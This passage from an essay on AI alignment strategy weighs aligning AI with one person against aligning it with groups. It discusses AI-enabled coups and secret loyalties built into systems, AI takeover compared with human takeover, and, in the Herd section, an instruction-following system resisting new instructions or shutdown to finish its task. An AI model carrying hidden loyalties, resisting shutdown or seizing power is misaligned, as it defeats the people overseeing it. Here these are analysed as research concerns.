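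A ministry could buy the technology Christiano described, AI systems that follow its instructions. But a person has to give those instructions, and the ministry serves the public partly because its employees can disobey that person. If one-person alignment worked perfectly, it would remove this protection.

Davidson and colleagues focus on AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attacks. They describe three dangers. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves instead of to their institution. Somebody could build a secret loyalty into a system, so that it appears to serve one body while serving another. Or a few people could keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves. Forethought, the research organisation that published the report, thinks heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced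 AI projects are the most likely to use such AI to attempt a coup, and that this could happen even in an established democracy.

In *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (2025), an interview with Robert Wiblin, Davidson described three routes to power. Plotters could turn an existing army's AI systems against the government, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on the office. These systems do not exist yet, so his reasoning shows how v could be low but not that it will be.

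People might also lose influence without a coup. In the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*, the computer scientist David Duvenaud discusses how people could gradually lose economic and political leverage once AI does their work. A government that depends on its citizens' labour and taxes has a reason to keep them content. If AI supplied the work and the revenue, the government could ignore them, even if every AI system it ran followed its instructions.

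Davidson and colleagues propose that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and give several parties access to the most advanced models. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. Most of these measures are not methods for combining people's preferences, but if they worked, they would raise v, because AI that served a few could do less damage to everyone else. In the second row of the table, the gain from raising v, p(1 − q), is 0.63, compared with 0.37 for raising p and 0.81 for raising q. So someone who fears a world where AI serves a few has another option besides solving alignment with many people.

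A rule against misuse requires a small part of multi-principal alignment. If the minister's AI refuses to destroy ballots, it is following a constraint that protects people who never gave it instructions, against the minister's wishes. Christiano's institutional route therefore seems plausible to me only if the AI systems keep some of the independence that officials have now.

 

### Whether serving a few could be worse than serving nobody

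*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025), a rough research note, compares a person who uses AI to take over the world with an AI system that takes over by itself. Davidson thinks it plausible that the person would be worse, because people fall far short of their own moral standards, whereas current AI models are more patient, honest and selfless than most people. He adds that future models may be less nice, because developers will train them more on economically useful work and less on being helpful, honest and harmless.

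The forum version of *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that people's values vary within a fairly narrow range, while the range for future AI systems is very wide because nobody knows much about what they will value. It adds that a person or system that seizes the world probably has worse values than average for its kind.

Suppose people are equally likely to score 4, 5 or 6 for the quality of their values, and AI systems are equally likely to score 0, 6 or 12. The average AI system scores 6 and the average person scores 5. But if only the worst third of each tries to take over, the choice is between a person who scores 4 and an AI system that scores 0. One reader of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people had considered the question before and concluded that takeover by a person was probably better in expectation.

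The answer also depends on how good the world would be if AI served nobody, which is the zero on the scale. In Kosoy's account, that world has almost nothing of value, so v would fall below 0 only if a dictatorship were worse than an empty world, for instance by causing suffering on a vast scale. Davidson's AI systems might seize power and still behave decently. If that counts as AI that serves nobody, the zero stands for a better world than Kosoy's, and an ordinary tyranny could fall below it.

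An attempt to make AI serve a few people could also end with AI that serves nobody. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that someone who attempts such a coup has to trust AI systems to seize power and cannot easily use other people to control them. If the systems have aims of their own, the coup is a good moment for them to act on those aims.

There are also reasons to think v could be fairly high. A ruler who owned all the world's wealth would gain almost nothing from the last small share, which might be enough to make everyone else comfortable. Another participant in Kosoy's discussion hoped that enough people care about enough others for some of the wealth to reach everybody. But rulers have often kept their subjects poor when sharing would have cost them little, sometimes because a prosperous population is harder to control.

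### Following instructions first

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, accepts much of this danger but still thinks that developers should start with AI that obeys particular people. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), he compares this kind of AI to a good employee. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) If the boss asks for a new European division, the employee proposes some plans and checks which one the boss wants, rather than committing the whole budget to his own plan, however good.

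Herd's main argument is that this approach allows for mistakes. Nobody has to work out what is good for humanity before switching the system on, and it stops when told to. If it decided to cure cancer by eliminating people, somebody could ask about its plan and cancel the plan before the system was powerful enough to carry it out. This requires AI to improve slowly enough for people to keep asking questions, which Herd expects.

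In *Intent alignment as a stepping stone to value alignment*, also from 2024, Herd argues that people could then use the obedient system to solve the harder problem of aligning AI with human values in general. In the formula's terms, progress with one person would raise q as well as p. If each extra point on p also added 0.6 of a point to q, the gain from raising p in the second row of the table would be 0.37 + 0.6 × 0.81, or about 0.86, slightly more than the 0.81 from raising q directly.

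Herd thinks it is unsafe to stop at obedience because someone malevolent will eventually get control of an obedient system, and most people could then die even though the alignment techniques worked. His plan therefore depends on keeping the number of such systems small, and he hopes for agreements like those that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. He would prefer to halt development altogether but doesn't expect that to happen.

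Herd later became less optimistic about the first stage too. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, he still considers instruction-following probably easier than aligning AI with human values, but harder than he had thought. A system that cares only about its latest instruction has a reason to resist a new one, which would stop it from finishing its task. He suggests ranking its goals so that shutting down on request comes first, staying open to future instructions second, and the current task third. He also says he has no good solution for conflicting instructions when a group is in charge. So even a system that obeys only its owners needs some multi-principal alignment if it has more than one owner.

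Elsewhere he gave a reason for not starting with a group. One person can tell the system to shut down, but humanity will never have an intention that specific. This is a good argument against making "what humanity wants" the first target. It is a weaker argument against starting with a small group, which can adopt a rule that any member may stop the system. Chloe might use such a rule to make Ben miss his deadline, but unnecessary delays may be acceptable when a system could endanger everyone.

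### Whether the holders would take the next step

Herd's plan depends on the people who control the obedient system later giving up that control. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction*, a forum post, argues that they would have strong reasons to keep it, because it would give them a great deal of power and a growing advantage over everyone else. The post concludes that aligning AI with society, through values and laws that democratic processes produce, should come first.

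If this is right, progress on aligning AI with one person lowers q. Suppose that each one-point increase in p lowers q by half a point. In the second row of the table, the gain from raising p becomes 0.37 − 0.5 × 0.81, or about −0.04. One-person research then does slight harm, even though AI serving a few people is still better than AI serving nobody.

One reader of the post objected that a thoughtful and altruistic team could use its obedient AI to speed up its own moral thinking and then act on the result. Another thought that distributing AI widely would prevent a few people from gaining control. A third argued that human intentions always include an unspoken request not to disrupt society, so a system that really understood its user would respect everyone else. The author replied that many people do want to disrupt society, which is true of anyone planning a coup.

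The objection about the altruistic team is stronger, but it relies on the right people getting there first. The post doesn't show that anyone could align a powerful AI with society before learning to align it with one person's instructions. It mainly gives a reason to prefer aligning with society first if both orders are possible. A compromise would be to bind the people who will control the system, by law or by requiring several people's consent to use it, while they are still weak enough to accept limits.

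### Choosing the later target

Thomas Cederborg, who writes about the choice of alignment targets, objected to another part of Herd's plan. He accepts that the first powerful AI may well follow instructions, but argues that group targets still need study now because somebody may use that AI to build one that acts for all of humanity. In one well-known description, Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition itself begins with a more limited system.

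Cederborg doubts both of the ways Herd's plan could work. If the AI is to choose the group target by itself, somebody must first give it a way of choosing, because people disagree about how to settle their disagreements. He compares expecting otherwise to expecting an AI that maximises paperclips to work out that it has the wrong goal. If the AI only assists the people who choose, it couldn't notice that it was steering them towards a terrible target, because it doesn't know what makes a target terrible.

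The second doubt seems too strong. An assistant that can't identify the best target might still detect that a rule lets a small minority hurt everyone else, and the people it works for could recognise that as a flaw. Cederborg grants that such an assistant might help a great deal. He denies only that anyone can be sure of it, which is enough to support his conclusion that some people should study the question beforehand.

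His worry also affects the formula, which gives AI that serves everyone a value of 1 whatever its group target. Cederborg thinks that one version of coherent extrapolated volition would lead to an outcome far worse than extinction, and that this version was fairly well known for a long time before anyone noticed the problem. If people chose a target like that, with a value of −1 instead of 1, the gain from raising q in the second row of the table would be 0.9 × (−1 − 0.1), or −0.99. Work on building AI for everyone would do harm unless somebody had also worked out which targets to avoid.

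An obedient AI also might not give people enough time to analyse group targets later. Cederborg imagines that the United Nations Security Council controls the only such AI and uses it to stop every rival project. The Council's five permanent members have agreed on a group target but want to examine it further. Then a new political movement whose leaders would veto the agreement comes close to winning power in one of the five countries. The current governments have to launch the group-aligned system before the election or risk losing the chance permanently, so they can rely only on analysis that is already complete.

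## Which reading the argument needs

A critic looks at the research behind Ana's assistant and says that it misses the real problem, because most AI systems serve people who disagree, like Ben, Chloe and Dev. A defender replies that this research is a necessary building block for the team's assistant. The reply could support any of four conclusions:

- One-person research is relevant to serving many people.
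- Nobody can skip it on the way to AI that serves many people.
- It should come first, so most of the effort should go to it now.
- Research on many principals can wait until researchers have finished it.

These conclusions have different consequences for a lab with ten researchers. If one-person research is merely relevant, the lab could assign one researcher to it, or none if other labs are doing it. If it can't be skipped, somebody has to do it, but not necessarily this lab. If it should come first, most of the ten should work on it. If research on many principals can wait, all ten should work on one-person research.

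The critic's complaint is just as ambiguous. "Misses the real problem" may mean that one-person research contributes nothing to serving a team, that it leaves part of the problem unsolved, or that it gets too much money. The defender can answer the charge that it contributes nothing by showing that it is relevant, and can accept that it leaves part of the problem unsolved, because a building block is only part of a solution. Showing relevance doesn't answer the complaint about money, since relevant research can still get too much of it.

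### The premises behind each conclusion

| Conclusion | Weakest premises that yield it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| One-person research is relevant | The logical reading, and the premise that one-person research helps engineers make systems serve the kind of target a group would choose | Evidence that nothing learned with one person helps with any such target |
| Nobody can skip it | The strict engineering reading | One route to a group's assistant that uses no one-person technique |
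| It should come first | Estimates of how hard each problem is, how fast each will advance without extra effort, and how good it would be to solve only the one-person problem | Better estimates that favour the group problem |
| Research on many principals can wait | The same estimates, and the premise that little of this research can usefully start early | A group project that would do more good now than the same people could do on the one-person problem |

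On the logical reading, the claim is only that a team's assistant must reliably serve some target. That would be true even if nobody had learned anything from research on Ana's assistant, so the defender needs evidence that such research helps. The evidence must also concern the kind of target a group would choose, because a better vending machine also serves a target more reliably. Such evidence is easy to find. For example, the system that wrote statements for people who disagreed about taxes used the same kind of preference learning as InstructGPT. One such case is enough to show that the research is relevant.

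A method that works for one person may still go badly wrong with many. Thomas Cederborg and Chi give an example in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* (2024). Nick Bostrom proposed a procedure for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right, in which delegates for each theory bargain over what to do in an imaginary parliament. One version of coherent extrapolated volition uses a similar parliament, but its delegates represent people. Under its rules, the more harm someone wants to do to others, the more influence they get.

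A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose that, if the talks between three delegates fail, each delegate has a one in three chance of deciding everything alone. If Ben's delegate wants to paint the office a colour that would reduce Chloe's welfare by 3 units, Chloe expects to lose 1 unit if the talks fail, so her delegate will concede about that much to reach a deal. If Ben's delegate instead wants Chloe to suffer, reducing her welfare by 90 units, her expected loss is 30 units, and her delegate will concede up to that much.

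Bostrom's procedure is harmless for one person, because few people believe a moral theory that demands that other theories suffer. But among billions of people, some want to hurt others. Cederborg says people overlooked this flaw for a long time. So even a relevant result from the one-person case may need testing on groups before anyone relies on it.

Whether anyone can skip one-person research depends on which techniques the defender means. By 2022, researchers could already train models on people's rankings. If every route to the team's assistant requires that technique, the work that produced it was necessary, but this is no reason to fund another one-person project now. To defend future work, the defender has to name a technique that every route requires and nobody has yet.

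A defender might say instead that a direct route exists but takes too long. In harfe's version of the ten-year example, aligning AI with the group directly takes 12 years, so a research team that wants to finish in time cannot skip the one-person problem. But this conclusion depends on a forecast, and a better forecast could overturn it.

The claim that research on aligning AI with one person should come first depends on neither the logical reading nor the strict engineering reading. Yudkowsky puts the developers' problem first although he expects little of the work to carry over to politics, and Critch accepts that one-person alignment is a prerequisite but would put extra effort elsewhere. So whether one problem is a prerequisite for another doesn't settle which one an additional researcher should work on.

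The claim that research on many principals can wait is stronger still. Suppose all ten of the lab's researchers work on Ana's assistant. Moving one to the team's assistant would lose 1 unit of progress on Ana's and produce benefits worth 5 units. Moving a second would lose 2 and gain 3, and moving a third would lose 3 and gain 1. The lab should therefore move two researchers. Eight would still work on the one-person problem, so it comes first, but the team's problem doesn't wait. It should wait only if moving even one researcher would lose more than it gains.

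Cederborg and Chi say that anyone who wants to postpone the study of group targets "must" have "some form of positive argument", and they consider two. The first is that somebody has already found a good target, which they think the flaw in the parliament refutes. The second is that either AI will be misaligned, making the choice of target irrelevant, or people will have plenty of time to choose one later, perhaps with help from AI assistants or from humans with enhanced intelligence. They reply that people who are very good at making an AI hit a target may be no better than anyone else at noticing what is wrong with the target.

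Waiting also assumes that the group's problem will stay much the same in the meantime. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group expects that even a narrow AI system good at modelling and persuading people would affect politics. In the office, Ana's assistant might become persuasive enough to change how Ben and Chloe vote before anyone has studied how a team with such assistants should vote.

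### Falling back on the logical reading

Suppose a foundation is deciding whether to fund a two-year study of how AI assistants should handle disputes within teams. The defender, who sits on its committee, advises waiting until researchers have solved the problem of aligning AI with one person. The critic asks why the study couldn't start now with existing assistants. The defender answers that an assistant that can't reliably do anything people want can't serve a team. The critic can't fault this answer, and the foundation doesn't fund the study.

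The defender's answer is true, but it only states the logical reading. To support the defender's advice, it would have to show that the study would be of little use now. If the committee had instead spent its whole budget training assistants on team votes from the first day, the answer would still be true, because any such assistant that served the team well would reliably carry out the team's votes. The answer is compatible with both decisions, so it is not a reason for either.

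The defender may not notice the switch, because words such as "need", "prerequisite" and "first" fit both the logical reading and the advice. The defender might also say that the assistant can't "even" serve one person. This changes the target to a human being and so brings in the person claim, which the canteen assistant example refuted.

The committee could expose the switch by asking the defender what discovery would change their advice. If no discovery about AI systems or the time available would change it, the defender is relying on the logical reading, which can't guide a budget. But the defender might say, for example, that the study should go ahead if assistants trained on small teams turned out to handle new disputes well. That is an empirical claim, and the committee can ask for evidence.

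A defender is sometimes right to fall back on the logical reading. If a critic says that one-person research contributes nothing, the defender can answer with the logical argument and one example of a technique that helped. But it would be a mistake to treat that answer as support for the advice about the budget.

### The critic's matching mistake

A single technique for groups that doesn't build on one-person work is enough to refute the strict engineering reading. One example is Critch and Krueger's idea of using research on discrimination to make a system ignore a committee's leaked discussions. One-person research could still save time in work on groups, even if it isn't required.

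To show that one-person research is useless, the critic would have to show that nothing researchers learn from it helps with any target a group might choose. This is very unlikely, since an assistant serving one person and an assistant serving a group can both game their rewards.

Suppose the critic persuades the lab that group research can't wait, and the lab moves two researchers to it. It would be a subtler version of the same mistake to conclude that one-person research shouldn't come first. Eight researchers are still working on one-person research and, on the lab's figures, they should be.

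In *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?*, Miller discusses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns a person's goals by working with that person. He allows that it might be useful, or at least a step in a useful direction, when there is only one user. But he thinks groups, with their factions and shifting alliances, are probably too complicated for it. This is a reason to do new research on groups, but it doesn't imply that the old research was wasted.

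A critic could also make the stronger claim that one-person research does harm. That claim needs further premises, such as Critch's view that better alignment only leads to earlier releases, or the view that people who control obedient AI will refuse to share it. Neither premise follows from showing that engineers could have started with a group.

### Harfe's comment and Critch and Krueger's report

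Replying to Miller, Harfe openly argues on grounds of difficulty that one-person alignment should come first. Harfe calls this order only "a reasonable strategy", which is a weaker claim than that nobody can skip the one-person problem. The one-person problem could also get more resources while the group problem still gets some.

Harfe gives only one of the estimates in the table, the one about difficulty. Harfe doesn't estimate how fast either kind of alignment will advance without extra effort, or how good a world with only one-person alignment would be. Harfe comes close to the last question by denying that someone who designs a system for one user wants to impose a random person's values on everybody. That is probably true of most designers, but how good that world would be depends more on what the systems' owners would do with them.

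So harfe's argument is incomplete, but harfe doesn't resort to the logical reading. Miller disputed the estimate of difficulty. Neither harfe nor Miller claimed that the meaning of "alignment" settled the matter.

Critch and Krueger show that someone can accept the prerequisite and still reject waiting to work on alignment with many people. They call success with many "highly unlikely" if the one-person problem stays unsolved. Their claim is empirical, since the logical reading would make success impossible. It is close to the strict engineering reading but allows exceptions.

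They also warn that a focus on the one-person problem alone "can be misleading". One reason they give for preparing early is the First World War, when military tactics lagged behind weapons such as the machine gun and mustard gas, and an unprecedented number of people died. They present their advice as a value judgement, not a forecast, and consider pessimism most useful when it prevents the outcome it predicts.

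Solving the one-person problem may also depend, to some extent, on work with many principals, which goes against the usual picture of one stage following another. Critch and Krueger expect that if people with different interests can oversee AI systems together, rival developers will have less reason to race, and each group will be less able to take risks that only it finds acceptable. Both benefits could arrive while the one-person problem is still unsolved, and less racing would leave more time to solve it.

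Their advice is limited too, because they recommend thinking in technical detail, which takes few resources, and don't say how many researchers should do it. A lab that keeps eight of its ten researchers on Ana's assistant could be following it.

### Does anyone hold the crude version?

A defender may object that nobody argues directly from the logical reading to a research plan. One can check this by looking for writers who conclude from that reading, without any further premise, that one-person research should come first or that research on many principals can wait.

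The nearest case is the page *Aligned to whom?* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where Yudkowsky and Soares's remark that the question is moot for now looks, read alone, like the crude inference. People may still need to agree on whom to align AI with before they know how to align it, if powerful AI is coming soon.

But Yudkowsky and Soares add a political premise. They fear a race for the prize, so they call the question a trap. On that premise, work on group targets would do harm now, which is a strategic argument for waiting. The argument probably doesn't cover all such work, since they offer coherent extrapolated volition as a proposal that doesn't encourage a race.

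A reader's comment on *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* gives another argument for waiting. The reader describes a plan that he attributes to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. The first powerful AI would stop AI research everywhere until people had settled which goals to give later systems, and how. The reader had heard of the plan only a few months earlier, so his account may not exactly match the institute's view. His argument assumes that the pause would last long enough. Cederborg and Chi doubt this because, even if all the world's voters controlled the pause together, a shrinking majority might act before it lost its majority.

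Gabriel reports a tendency closer to the crude version. He says that for some people who believe engineers can load any values later, this belief carries the "tacit implication" that the philosophical questions can be delayed. He doesn't name them. Their belief is stronger than the logical reading because it is a claim about what engineers will be able to do. Even so, it doesn't justify delay, because someone still has to choose the values before the system is used.

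Vojta Kovarik makes almost exactly the crude form of the argument in a comment on *The self-unalignment problem*, a forum post about aligning AI with people whose own wishes conflict. He says that people are so unlike ideal decision-makers that researchers "should first understand" how to align AI with finite-state machines, which are very simple devices such as a turnstile that is either locked or unlocked. He argues that this understanding should come first because it is a prerequisite, though not enough by itself. But he calls this an exaggerated version of what he believes, and he is comparing people with simple machines, not one person with many.

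Readers who commented on *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* also gave further premises when they disagreed with it:

- One reader supported the research but wasn't convinced that people already working on AI safety should switch to it. He thought they should plan for the next two or three critical years, and he doubted that governments or armies would hand power to an autonomous AI, even one that shared their values.
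- Another didn't see how anyone could apply the research to present-day AI models, and so didn't consider it a priority.
- A third argued that aligning an AI with one person or a small group is enough if those people want everybody's values satisfied, because the AI would then serve everybody.

The third reader's argument would make multi-principal alignment a by-product of single-principal alignment, but it depends on who the person is. If Ana wants Ben and Chloe to get what they want, her assistant has a reason to help them, though it still has to decide what to do when they disagree. If she wants to hurt them, it will help with that instead. So the argument needs a premise about the character of whoever controls the AI, and that premise is about the value of solving only the one-person problem.

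None of these writers relies on the logical reading alone, so the defender's objection is largely right about published arguments. But people are often more careful in writing than in funding meetings, and a field can neglect a subject without anyone arguing that it should. In a comment on *How to specify an alignment target*, Herd says he thinks the study of alignment targets has "fallen out of favor" because researchers turned to understanding and directing current AI systems. He wants the first powerful AI to follow instructions, but he still considers the study of targets important work that somebody has to do. If he is right about the cause, a better argument about prerequisites may change little, and a few more discoveries like the flaw in the parliament might do more to bring researchers back to it.
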